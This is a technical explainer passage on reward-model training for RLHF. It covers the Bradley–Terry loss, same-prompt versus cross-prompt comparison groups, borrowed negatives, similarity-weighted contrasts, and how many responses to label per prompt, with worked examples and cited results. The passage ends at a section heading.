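# Comparison groups and ranking losses in training reward models

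## How a scorer learns quality from comparisons

A reward model, or scorer, takes a prompt x and one of a language model's responses to it, y, and returns a number r(x, y) for the quality of the response. Developers train scorers because human judges cannot read every response produced during training, and because nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that made scorers common, people compare some responses, a scorer learns to predict their choices, and developers then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

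Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on many language models. A user asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The judge preferred GPT-4's answer. The training data includes the prompt, the preferred response (y_w) and the rejected response (y_l), but not the reason for the preference. The rejected answer was both out of date and short, so from this pair alone a scorer could learn to give higher scores to longer answers just as easily as to up-to-date ones.

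To build most scorers, developers take a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a small one that turns the model's internal summary of the text (4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B) into a single score. The score gap is the difference between two scores. A comparison group is the set of responses that the training procedure or judges compare with one another, usually all the responses to one prompt.

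The usual size of that group fell and then rose again. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four responses, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more options, and trained on all four scores at once. Stiennon and colleagues used pairs in their 2020 work on summaries. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine responses, again to save time, and split each ranking into its 6 to 36 pairs.

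### Why judges compare instead of rating

A judge could instead rate each response alone, say from 1 to 7, and a pointwise loss could fit the score to that rating. Ziegler and colleagues asked people for absolute ratings early on, but people found it hard to make fine distinctions consistently. In experiments on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as absolute ratings.

The most direct measurement comes from outside language modelling. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave seven tasks to workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 workers per task. They randomly assigned each worker to a version that asked for numbers or one that asked which of two items had the larger number. They then converted the numeric answers into orderings so that they could count errors the same way for both versions. Comparing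 produced fewer errors and took less time on all seven tasks. For distances between cities, the error rate was 17% for comparisons and 46% for numeric answers. For counting spelling mistakes, the median worker took 144 seconds with comparisons and 525 with numeric answers. The task most like judging a chatbot's prose was rating advertising taglines, where the error rates were nearly equal, at 29% for comparisons and 31% for numeric answers. Taglines have no right answer, so error on that task meant disagreement between workers.

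A comparison also carries less information than a rating, since it yields a single bit, while a rating from 0 to 100 can take about a hundred values. In the model Shah and colleagues analysed, the estimation error falls at the same rate with the number of judgements under either method, so comparing is better only when its noise is low enough.

Ratings and comparisons of the same responses often disagree. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both independently and found that the order implied by 1–7 ratings differed from the direct choice in 58% of 500 human comparisons and 59.4% of some 42,000 comparisons by GPT-3.5-Turbo. These rates overstate the conflict, because "equal" was a possible verdict, so two equal ratings beside a clear choice counted as a disagreement, and the disputed pairs tended to be close in quality. Bansal and colleagues also trained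 one scorer on each kind of data and used each to pick the best of several responses. When humans evaluated the results by comparison, the scorer trained on comparisons beat the base model by 11.2 points of win rate and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When humans evaluated by rating, the scorer trained on ratings did better, with a gain of 5 points against 4. Some of the apparent superiority of comparisons therefore comes from testing with comparisons.

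*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues that feedback giving only the order of responses has fundamental limits, and reports that feedback that also gives the size of each preference produced models with better preference ratings and higher scores on preference benchmarks. Comparisons are still the default, largely because, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they are simple and fit naturally with probabilistic models of choice. But people make these judgements under instructions and time pressure, and a labeller may reward a confident answer that is wrong. The labellers who produced training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

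### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

Turning such judgements into scores takes an assumption about how quality leads to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalized in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. Every competitor has a positive strength, and its chance of beating another is its share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as e raised to a score lets the score take any value, positive or negative. For a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt this gives

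P(y_w beats y_l) = e^r(x, y_w) / (e^r(x, y_w) + e^r(x, y_l)).

Dividing top and bottom by the first term leaves

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to the Bradley–Terry curve. Each response has a fixed true quality, each judge perceives that quality with a personal error, and the judge picks whichever response seems better. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry formula. If it follows a Gaussian, the result is Thurstone's 1927 model, which has a very similar curve. Practitioners prefer the logistic version because it fits the data well and is convenient.

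Training looks for the scorer under which the judgements that people actually made are most probable. Taking the logarithm, so that probabilities add instead of multiplying, and flipping the sign, so that smaller is better, gives the loss for one comparison:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

Suppose the preferred response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, the probability that the model assigns to the judge's choice is σ(0.8) = 0.690, and the loss is −log 0.690 = 0.371. Call that probability p. The derivative of the loss is −(1 − p) with respect to the preferred score and +(1 − p) with respect to the rejected one. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it pushes the preferred score up with a force of 0.310 and the rejected score down with the same force. The force depends on how surprising the judgement was:

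| Score gap (preferred minus rejected) | Probability of the judge's choice | Loss | Push on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.310 | 1.171 | 0.690 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.8 | 0.690 | 0.371 | 0.310 |
| 3.0 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

A pair has a large effect on training when the scorer's ordering disagrees with the label, whether the scorer or the labeller made the mistake, and almost no effect when the scorer already orders it correctly by a wide margin.

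Training changes the scores only by changing the network's weights. Liu and colleagues show that in the simple case where a score is a weighted sum of features of the text, training is logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. Each comparison raises the weights of features that the preferred response has more of. If a feature has the same value in both responses, that pair doesn't change its weight.

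The model also treats the gap between two responses' scores as the log odds that one is preferred to the other. If 70 of 100 judges prefer one response, the average loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With only one judgement on a pair, the loss has no minimum, because a larger gap always lowers it further. This can lead to overfitting, and short training is one common guard against it. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a single pass over the data as the usual practice.

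The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same probability, loss and gradient with respect to the scores as 1.2 and 0.4. Because the loss doesn't set a zero point, Ouyang and colleagues had to set one by shifting all scores so that responses written by their labellers averaged zero. If responses are compared only within prompts, the shift could differ for each prompt without changing the loss (discussed in "What scores mean between prompts"). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility.

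Giving each response a single number also forces the responses into a single order. If most judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. Four responses have six pairwise probabilities, but the model has only three free numbers to match them, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Fang and colleagues count this among the model's main limitations.

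### Many games for few players, or one game each

An early use of the Bradley–Terry model was ranking players in tournaments, where a modest number of players meet repeatedly. Public rankings of chatbots work the same way. Sun and colleagues cite an arena that ran more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average. Each model gets one score, which can be estimated well from that much data, and there is no need to predict scores for models that have not yet been compared.

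In a scorer's training set, each response appears in one comparison, or in a few if the labeller ranked a larger group. N responses in separate pairs give N/2 comparisons, but estimating N unrelated scores from random pairs takes at least on the order of N log N. Repeating the same comparisons would not help, because a common ranking requires a chain of comparisons linking every response to every other, and separate pairs have no links between them.

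The method works because the scorer computes every score from the text with one set of weights, rather than estimating a separate number for each response. A comparison between two summaries of one article therefore also changes the scores of summaries that no judge has seen. Sports analysts do something similar when they predict a new team's strength from its line-up or funding, and statisticians worked out the linear version as early as 1973. Sun and colleagues prove that a network trained this way approaches the true preference probabilities as comparisons accumulate. Their proof assumes that quality varies smoothly with a fixed numerical representation of the text and that training gets close to the best possible fit. In practice, developers usually retrain the language model that produces this representation, so the theorem is reassuring but does not quite cover most reward models.

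The drawback is that much of a score comes from generalization. When two responses have not been compared, either directly or through a chain of other comparisons, their relative score depends on what the network has learned from other texts.

### What people do with the scores

How much that matters depends on the use. Four uses recur in the sections that follow, and Lambert describes versions of all of them.

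- **Best-of-n selection** samples n responses to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.
- **Reinforcement learning with a common baseline** makes a response more likely if its score exceeds a reference level shared by all prompts, such as the average over a training batch, and less likely if it falls short.
- **Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)**, which the company DeepSeek introduced, samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts that group's mean score from each one, in the original version also dividing by the group's standard deviation.
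- **Filtering a dataset** by pooled selection puts responses to many prompts into one pool and keeps the highest-scored for further training.

Best-of-n selection and GRPO's subtraction of the group mean use only score differences between responses to the same prompt, which are what the pairwise loss trains. Using one baseline for all prompts, or selecting from responses pooled across prompts, means comparing scores from different prompts. A scorer can do badly at this even if it correctly orders every pair of responses to the same prompt.

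Someone building a scorer should therefore decide first what it will be used for, and then whether judges will compare only responses to the same prompt or also responses across prompts. The next choices are how many responses to collect for each prompt and which ones to pair. With a fixed labelling budget, larger groups mean fewer prompts. The builder then has to arrange the comparisons into training batches. Ouyang and colleagues found that scattering the pairs from one ranking through the data led to overfitting. The loss can be the pairwise one above, a variant that accounts for ties or strength of preference, or a listwise loss on three or more scores together. Finally, the builder should test the scorer on comparisons it has not seen, starting with within-prompt accuracy, the share of same-prompt pairs that it orders correctly.

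## Comparing responses to the same prompt or to different prompts

Nearly every preference dataset pairs responses to the same prompt, but the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't require this. A judge could also compare an answer about South African politics with a poem that a different user asked for. Sun and colleagues argue that mixing prompts produces better reward models from the same number of judgements, and their simulations support this. It is much less clear whether people could make such judgements.

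### The case for keeping to one prompt

Suppose a response's score is the sum of d(x), which depends only on the prompt x (its difficulty, for example), and q(x, y), which depends on how well the response y handles that prompt. When two responses answer the same prompt, d(x) cancels and the score gap is q(x, y₁) − q(x, y₂). When they answer different prompts, the gap also contains d(x₁) − d(x₂). For example, a correct one-line answer to an easy question and a long, partly wrong proof differ in topic, difficulty and expected length, and a one-bit label doesn't show which of these differences determined the preference.

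The judge's question is also clearer when both responses answer the same prompt. In a typical protocol, from *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), annotators saw a prompt and two anonymous responses and picked the one that better satisfied the prompt, considering qualities such as factuality, completeness and writing quality. An equivalent question is hard to word for two prompts, because the judge would need a common scale for, say, a recipe and legal advice. With a single prompt, even the person who wrote it can be the judge, as in *Users as Annotators* (2025), where chat users choose between two models' answers to their own question.

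Zerman, Hulusic and colleagues note in *The Relation Between MOS and Pairwise Comparisons* that the vast majority of pairwise studies of image and video quality also compare versions of the same picture, which simplifies the task and makes the results consistent for that picture. *Pairwise Comparisons Are All You Need* (2024) also attributes more consistent annotation to same-content pairs.

Some datasets hold more than the prompt constant. The training data for *RightDiff* (2026) includes pairs of programs in which one is a copy of the other with a bug inserted. Error comments and similar giveaways were also removed from these pairs, so little except the bug can explain the preference.

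The drawback of holding so much fixed is that two responses sampled from one model for one prompt are often about equally good, which makes the label nearly random. Developers can get more varied responses to the same prompt by changing how they sample. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes sampling from models of several sizes, because varied responses are easier to annotate (see "How many responses to collect per prompt, and which to pair"). Comparing responses to different prompts is another way to get more variety.

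### The argument for mixing prompts

Sun and colleagues begin with what a scorer has to get right. To find the best response, a developer needs the correct order and can ignore the exact probabilities. They call this requirement order consistency. If r is true quality and r̂ is the scorer, then for any two prompt–response pairs

(r̂(x₁, y₁) − r̂(x₂, y₂)) · (r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂)) > 0.

They then prove that a scorer that agrees closely enough with the judges' labels will also mostly agree with the true order. Suppose the scorer matches the labels with probability at least 1 − δε, and the judges are right with probability at least √(ε² + 1 − 3ε) + ε on all but a share κ of pairs. Then the scorer orders a pair correctly with probability at least 1 − 4ε − κ − δ. This holds whether the prompts x₁ and x₂ are the same or different.

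This guarantee requires very accurate judges. At ε = 0.05 they must be right at least 97% of the time on almost every pair, whereas the labellers for InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The definition is also stricter than some uses require, since best-of-n selection needs only the order within each prompt. And it assumes there is a true order between a recipe and a piece of legal advice, which a sceptic would question.

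The second argument is that labels are more accurate when the gap is wider. This follows from Sun and colleagues' assumption that a judge picks the better response with probability σ(β × |gap|), where β is the judge's ability. A judge with β = 0 guesses at random, and one with a very large β is almost always right.

Their Proposition 10 assumes that the quality of responses to each prompt follows a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and variance. On average, two responses to randomly chosen prompts are then at least as far apart in quality as two responses to one prompt. Theorem 11 shows that labels for cross-prompt pairs are also at least as accurate on average, provided the distributions share a symmetric, single-peaked shape and accuracy rises with the gap at a diminishing rate. When prompts have different means, the cross-prompt gaps centre away from zero, which makes them larger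 in absolute terms. Different spreads also widen the gaps. If responses to two prompts have standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the cross-prompt gap has standard deviation √(s₁² + s₂²), which is never smaller than (s₁ + s₂)/√2, the average for the two same-prompt gaps.

If the within-prompt variance is 1 and the judge has β = 1, the gap between two responses to the same prompt has variance 1 + 1 = 2, and averaging σ(|gap|) over that distribution gives 72.5% correct labels. If the prompts' means also vary with variance 1, a response to a random prompt has total variance 2, so the cross-prompt gap has variance 4 and the judge labels 77.8% of pairs correctly. Sun and colleagues report 67.5% for the first case and 72.5% for a variance twice as large. Those figures correspond to gap variances of 1 and 2, and they omit a doubling that the paper's own derivation includes. Either way, mixing prompts improves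 label accuracy by about five percentage points.

However, half of the cross-prompt variance in this example comes from differences between the prompts' means, so in one pair out of four, even a perfect judge would prefer the response that ranks lower relative to its own prompt's mean. Those labels are correct, and a scorer that reads the prompt can learn from them. But part of what it learns is which prompts tend to get high-quality responses, and best-of-n selection doesn't use that information.

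### What the simulations found

Sun and colleagues tested the idea with six base models: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning on demonstrations by GPT-4. The prompts came from two Anthropic datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, with about 42,000 training prompts each. An existing reward model, called a gold scorer, supplied the labels in place of human judges. The experimenters added errors to the labels using the formula above with β = 1.

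They trained scorers on 40,000 labels in each condition. In the same-prompt condition, they compared two random responses to one prompt, and in the cross-prompt condition, they compared two prompt–response pairs drawn at random from the whole dataset. The scorers were small models that read a fixed numerical representation of the text. To evaluate them, they sampled 500 responses to each of about 2,300 test prompts, used the scorer to choose one, and measured how much the gold score improved. Cross-prompt training did better across the two datasets, the six base models and three kinds of scorer, one trained with the Bradley–Terry loss and two with a classification loss (covered in "Pairwise losses, strength of preference and ties").

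Two artificial conditions help to explain why. The experimenters ranked ten responses to each prompt by gold score, then paired the middle two as "similar" and the best and worst as "diversified". With similar pairs, same-prompt training often produced scorers that barely improved on the base model, and cross-prompt training did far better. With diversified pairs, cross-prompt training lost most of its advantage but did no evident harm. Randomly sampled same-prompt pairs had gaps about as narrow as those between similar pairs, so ordinarily collected data may well lack variety too.

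The result for similar pairs is surprising. If every prompt contributes only middling responses, the score gaps between responses to different prompts come mostly from differences between the prompts. Yet the scorers trained on these pairs became better at choosing among 500 responses to one prompt. Some of what makes one prompt's typical response score higher than another's must therefore also affect how responses to the same prompt score, at least for these gold scorers.

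### Whether people could supply the labels

A gold scorer can compare responses to different prompts, but the order it gives them may be arbitrary. Sun and colleagues used open-source scorers, including some by Dong and colleagues. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes one preference collection from Dong's group, which contains 700,000 pairs, each with one prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. If the gold scorers learned from data like this, their training did not determine how a good recipe should score relative to good legal advice. Such a scorer might give the recipe 3.1 and the advice 1.8 for no reason that a person would recognise. The simulated judge would still treat the 1.3 gap as a real difference in quality and prefer the recipe 79% of the time.

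The evaluation can't detect this problem, because best-of-500 selection only compares responses to the same prompt and the same gold scorer grades the result. The experiments are good evidence that cross-prompt labels are an efficient way to copy an existing scorer, but weaker evidence about collecting preferences from people.

Theorem 11 also assumes that the judge is equally able in both conditions. In the Gaussian example, accuracy depends on β² times the variance of the gap, and mixing prompts doubles the variance. If β fell from 1 to 0.71 because the comparison became harder, accuracy would return to 72.5% and mixing prompts would have no advantage. A drop that large seems possible when the judge has to compare, for example, a recipe with legal advice.

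The most relevant evidence from human judges comes from video. Zerman and colleagues had 15 people compare compressed videos of different scenes and asked which had the better quality "in terms of compression artifacts". When they added these judgements to the usual same-scene ones, the scores for all scenes were on a common scale and agreed better with separate ratings. The confidence intervals were also narrower than when they added a similar number of extra same-scene judgements instead. So people can compare across contents when the question is narrow and the same kind of defect appears in all of them. Asking which of two answers to different prompts contains more factual errors might work similarly, but it is more doubtful that asking which is more helpful overall would.

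The theory's results also conflict on how far apart in quality the compared responses should be. Corollary 7 of Sun and colleagues bounds the error in an estimated score gap by a quantity divided by p(1 − p), where p is roughly the probability that one response wins. This divisor falls from 0.25 at a gap of 0 to 0.045 at a gap of 3 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. A judgement between two responses that are far apart is nearly always correct but reveals little about the size of the gap, so a label's accuracy is not a good measure of how informative it is. The corollary, which also appears in the conference version, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025), therefore favours comparing pairs that are fairly close in quality, whereas Theorem 11 favours wider gaps.

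*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025), a follow-up by the same three researchers, offers a better one. It considers a scorer whose last step is a weighted sum of features. The information a comparison provides about the weights is p(1 − p) multiplied by a matrix built from the difference between the two responses' features. The most useful pairs are therefore close in score but different in content. In the Gaussian example, mixing prompts lowers the average of p(1 − p) from about 0.18 to 0.15, a loss of one sixth. Mixing is still worthwhile if larger differences in features more than make up for this loss, which is plausible when the responses are about different things.

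Experiments by Shen and colleagues fit this explanation. They compared eight rules for choosing which pairs to label, using three base models and, again, labels from a gold scorer. In most cases, drawing the candidates from different prompts made learning more efficient. The improvement was largest for the rule that selects pairs with the closest scores under the current scorer. If wide gaps were the main benefit of mixing prompts, this rule should have improved the least, because it selects near-ties.

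Shen and colleagues also say the approach could fail if what counts as a good response changes abruptly from one prompt to the next, because what the model learns from one prompt wouldn't transfer to another. They expect the standard for a good response to change more smoothly, as when a small rewording of a prompt leaves the best answer unchanged. No one seems to have independently replicated the results so far, or tested the approach by having people compare chatbot responses to different prompts.

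### Borrowed responses as negatives

A second weakness of same-prompt pairs is that a scorer can often order them correctly without using the prompt, because both responses are usually on topic. If 80% of the preferred responses are longer, a scorer that only counts words gets 80% of the pairs right. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025) addresses this by splitting a score into a part that depends on the response alone and a part that depends on the response and the prompt together. It uses the first part to prioritise training examples.

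Liu, Xiong and colleagues tackle the problem by borrowing responses from other prompts. They take one training example, with its prompt, preferred response and rejected response, and add the preferred and rejected responses from two other examples chosen at random. The six responses form 15 pairs under the original prompt:

- One pair is the original comparison, and it keeps its label.
- In eight pairs, one response belongs to the prompt and the other doesn't. The response that belongs wins, even if the judge originally rejected it.
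- In six pairs, neither response belongs, and the label is a tie.

Long or heavily formatted responses now lose when they answer the wrong question, so length and formatting become less reliable clues to which response is preferred. No judge has to label these comparisons. The rule assumes that a rejected response is still an acceptable answer to its own prompt. This is doubtful if the judge rejected the response for being harmful and the borrowed response is a polite refusal.

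These pairs are easy to confuse with the cross-prompt comparisons of Sun and colleagues. In these pairs, y′ was written for another prompt, but the loss compares r(x, y) with r(x, y′), so both scores use the same x. Training on these pairs teaches the reward model to judge relevance to x but, as with any same-prompt pair, doesn't help put scores for different prompts on a common scale.

The method makes 14 new pairs from every original one, and most are too easy to be useful. Liu, Xiong and colleagues ran an already trained model on a random half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. Together with the original data this gave 2.4 million examples. They then compared the two models on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known answers:

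| RewardBench category | Accuracy without borrowed responses | Accuracy with them |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77% | 96.51% |
| Chat Hard | 51.54% | 65.57% |
| Safety | 78.54% | 83.90% |
| Reasoning | 94.58% | 90.62% |
| Average | 80.61% | 84.15% |

The large gain on Chat Hard came with a loss of four points on reasoning. Liu, Xiong and colleagues suggest that length and formatting matter less in mathematics and code to begin with. Off-topic negatives also don't train a reward model to find mistakes in on-topic solutions, which the pairs with inserted bugs are meant to do.

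Training with borrowed responses also improved the models' selections. When they picked the best of 64 responses, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 40.52% to 62.82%, and the average length of the chosen response fell from 2,992 characters to 1,770. In another test, the experimenters added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred training responses. The model trained with borrowed responses was less likely to choose responses that opened with the phrase.

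The ties seem to have contributed little. Language models trained with them had a length-adjusted win rate of 52.49%, compared with 51.73% without them, and the version without ties did slightly better on MT-Bench, a second benchmark. All these experiments used a model that reads two responses together and predicts the winner, so the gains may differ in size for a scorer that reads one response at a time. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that borrowing responses from other prompts is effective.

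A more recent method aims to make the reward model account for relevance without using responses to other prompts. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, by Lu, Yang and colleagues, trains a decoder to reconstruct the prompt's intent from the response and uses the reconstruction error to guide the reward model's training. A response that would suit almost any prompt contains little information about the one it answers, so the reconstruction should be poor.

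### Contrasts weighted by similarity

It is also possible to reuse existing labels across prompts. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Preference Optimization*, do this in a method that trains a language model directly on preferences. They build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which has no separate scorer. DPO treats a response as having the score

k · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + k · log Z(x),

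where π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen reference model, k is a constant, and Z(x) depends only on the prompt. With two responses to the same prompt, the Z(x) terms cancel, which is fortunate because they are very hard to compute.

Yin and colleagues contrast every preferred response with every rejected response in the same training batch, including those from other prompts. Z(x) doesn't cancel between different prompts, but they omit it anyway. They argue that similar prompts have similar values of Z(x), and that giving dissimilar prompts a small weight limits the error from omitting it. Each contrast gets a weight exp(−d/τ), where d is the distance between the two prompts' numerical representations and τ is a constant. They then scale the weights for each preferred response to add up to 1, and multiply each score gap inside the loss by its weight. For example, if a batch has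 eight unrelated prompts, with d = 1 between them and τ = 0.5, the same-prompt contrast has weight 1 before scaling and each of the other seven has weight 0.135. After scaling, the same-prompt contrast has about 51% of the total weight.

Yin and colleagues tested several weightings on Mistral 7B, trained on Anthropic's dialogue data. GPT-4 judged how often the resulting model's answers beat the preferred responses in the test set:

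| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO, same-prompt pairs only | 72.26% |
| All contrasts weighted equally | 68.36% |
| 80% of the weight on the same-prompt pair, the rest spread evenly | 69.92% |
| Weighted by similarity, each prompt's two responses in the same batch | 78.52% |
| Weighted by similarity, responses shuffled separately | 75.00% |

Treating all prompts as comparable produced a worse model than DPO, while weighting by similarity produced a better one. Shen and colleagues cite this work as support for cross-prompt annotation, but it supports only a qualified version of that idea. Nobody judged the cross-prompt pairs. The method assumes that a preferred answer to one question is better than a rejected answer to another, although the preferred answer may have been the better of two bad ones and the rejected answer the worse of two good ones.

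The gain is uncertain. The win rates are consistent with a test on 512 prompts, which would give each a standard error of about two points. The method also compares responses only within the batch on one processor, which held at most eight prompts in these runs. Random batches of that size seldom include two closely related prompts, so it is hard to be sure that related prompts produced the improvement. Results elsewhere were mixed. On summarization, similarity weighting reached 50.00% against 48.83% for DPO, but with separately shuffled responses, LLaMA 2 7B did worse than under DPO, at 61.33% against 63.67%. *Diffusion-RPO* (2024) extends the loss to image generators.

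### Choosing a grouping

The four arrangements differ in which scores the loss compares and in who or what decides the label:

| Grouping | Scores compared | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Same-prompt pair | r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂) | A judge |
| Cross-prompt comparison | r(x₁, y₁) and r(x₂, y₂) | A judge |
| Borrowed negative | r(x, y) and r(x, y′), with y′ written for another prompt | A rule |
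| Similarity-weighted contrast | r(x₁, y₁) and r(x₂, y₂), with more weight on similar prompts | Two separate judgements, combined by assumption |

Same-prompt pairs are the better choice when people supply the labels and the scores will be used only to compare responses to the same prompt, as in best-of-n selection or GRPO. If the responses are too alike, sampling from several models is safer to try first than mixing prompts, because the judge still answers the same question.

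Cross-prompt comparisons are most attractive when the labels come from an existing scorer that the developer wants to copy. With human judges, they make sense if the question is narrow enough to mean the same thing for every prompt and the scores must be comparable between prompts, as in pooled selection (see "What scores mean between prompts"). A developer could follow the video researchers and add some cross-prompt judgements to a mainly same-prompt dataset, after running a pilot to measure how often judges agree on each kind of pair.

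Borrowed negatives need no annotation and work with either kind of comparison. They are useful when the reward model gives high scores to fluent but irrelevant answers, provided the developer checks accuracy on mathematics and code separately. Similarity-weighted contrasts are mainly an option when the good and bad responses in the data belong to different prompts, leaving no same-prompt pairs. They need batches that contain related prompts, so the developer may have to group the data by topic first.

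## How many responses to collect per prompt, and which to pair

Suppose a developer can pay for 36,000 pairwise labels. The developer could collect two responses for each of 36,000 prompts, or nine responses for each of 1,000 prompts, since nine responses make 36 pairs. The second dataset contains much less information, and a scorer learns different things from it.

### More prompts or more responses per prompt

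Pairs under one prompt have a topic and a standard of judgement in common, and often a labeller. A labeller who misreads the question may get many of the 36 labels wrong together. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people in one household. Suppose each pair's contribution to the training gradient has a correlation of ρ with the contribution of any other pair under the same prompt. Then n pairs, arriving in groups of m per prompt, are worth

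n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent pairs. The divisor is called the design effect. At an illustrative ρ of 0.2, the 36 pairs from one prompt are worth 36 / (1 + 35 × 0.2) = 4.5 independent ones. No number of pairs from that prompt could be worth more than 1/ρ, or 5.

The formula follows from a variance that Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, derive for another purpose, estimating how different two language models are. With M responses to each of N prompts, the variance of their estimate is

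V_between / N + V_within / (NM),

where V_between measures variation from prompt to prompt and V_within measures variation among responses to the same prompt. Extra responses shrink only the second term, while extra prompts shrink both. If ρ is V_between's share of the total, the whole expression equals the variance for NM independent responses multiplied by 1 + (M − 1)ρ. For a fixed total, Oyama and colleagues conclude that one response per prompt is best. The nearest equivalent for pairwise training is one pair per prompt.

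That conclusion assumes that new prompts are free and that the budget counts only responses. When labels are cheap and the main expense is generating and reading responses, a somewhat larger group does better, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of responses. At ρ = 0.2:

| Responses to the prompt | Pairs | Worth in independent pairs | Worth per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
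| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 15 | 3.9 | 0.66 |
| 9 | 36 | 4.5 | 0.50 |

Groups of four responses are best here, while groups of two and three tie for best at ρ = 0.5. These figures are rough because two pairs that share a response are probably more alike than two that don't, and a single ρ doesn't account for this. A developer could get a realistic ρ from a pilot by measuring how much of the variation in the pairs' gradients lies between prompts.

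The design effect also doesn't account for what the scorer learns. New prompts add topics and standards for a good answer, which should help most with prompts the scorer has never seen. From extra responses to the same prompt, the scorer learns finer distinctions among answers to one question, which matter more when it will pick the best of 64 responses than when it only has to reject bad ones.

The same trade-off arises when training models that match text passages to search queries, although the labels there mark relevant passages rather than preferences. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) tests it directly. It holds the total number of labels roughly fixed and compares one label on every query with two on half the queries, three on a third and four on a quarter. The more labels each query had, the lower the first relevant passage tended to appear in the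 results. The paper recommends covering more queries when people do the labelling, and increasing both the number of queries and the labels per query when a language model does it cheaply.

### Ranking the responses or judging each pair

A labeller who judges every pair of nine responses separately makes 36 judgements and sees each response eight times. Ranking the nine means reading each response perhaps once or twice. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so identifying one takes at least 19 yes-or-no comparisons, about half of 36. With four responses, the minimum is five comparisons instead of six, so ranking saves little.

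The other labels come from assuming that the labeller is consistent, so that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. A ranking can't contain a cycle, so the developer can't use cycles as a sign of how noisy the judgements are. A single mistake can also affect many pairs. If a labeller puts the best of nine responses last, all eight pairs that include it get the wrong label.

Data on how long people take to rank chatbot responses are hard to find. The closest experiment is with simulated robots. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface where people watch two groups of short videos and choose the group closer to the desired behaviour. This isn't a full ranking, but like a ranking, each choice yields several pairs.

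They first used simulated judges on six tasks, with a budget of 400 comparisons. Comparing single videos gave 400 pairs, while comparing groups that an algorithm suggested gave 1,209 on average. Robots trained on the larger set earned 41.3% more reward after normalisation, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.107). In a third version, the judge chose groups that ran evenly from bad behaviour to good. This gave 690 pairs and a significant improvement of 69.3% over single videos. However, the judge chose these groups using the true rewards, which a person would have to estimate by watching the videos.

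When every method had the same number of pairs, the suggested groups did significantly worse than single videos, with a mean normalised reward of −0.003 against 0.582. Pairs from one group judgement give overlapping information, and some are wrong because a poor video in the better group still counts as a winner. Kompatscher and colleagues also tried using every possible pair between two groups, but training often settled on a poor behaviour, so they kept only as many pairs as the larger group had videos.

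Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning then spent 21 minutes giving feedback with each interface. They produced 86.7% more pairs with the group version, and 10.8% of those were wrong, compared with 12.8% for single videos. The resulting robots scored 1,043 on average against 648, but the difference was again not statistically significant. Participants found the group version harder to use. The gain in speed may not carry over to chatbots, since people can watch eight short videos far faster than they can read eight long answers.

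When a language model is the judge, a third option is to have it rate each response separately and derive the pairs from the ratings, which takes nine calls for nine responses. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared this with asking the same judge to compare pairs directly. Models trained on the rating-based pairs averaged 43.45 on five benchmarks, compared with 41.47 for those trained on direct comparisons, even though rating takes fewer calls. The researchers suggest that reading two responses at once overloads the judge. Their result is for one AI judge, not for people.

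### Easy pairs, near-ties and the middle

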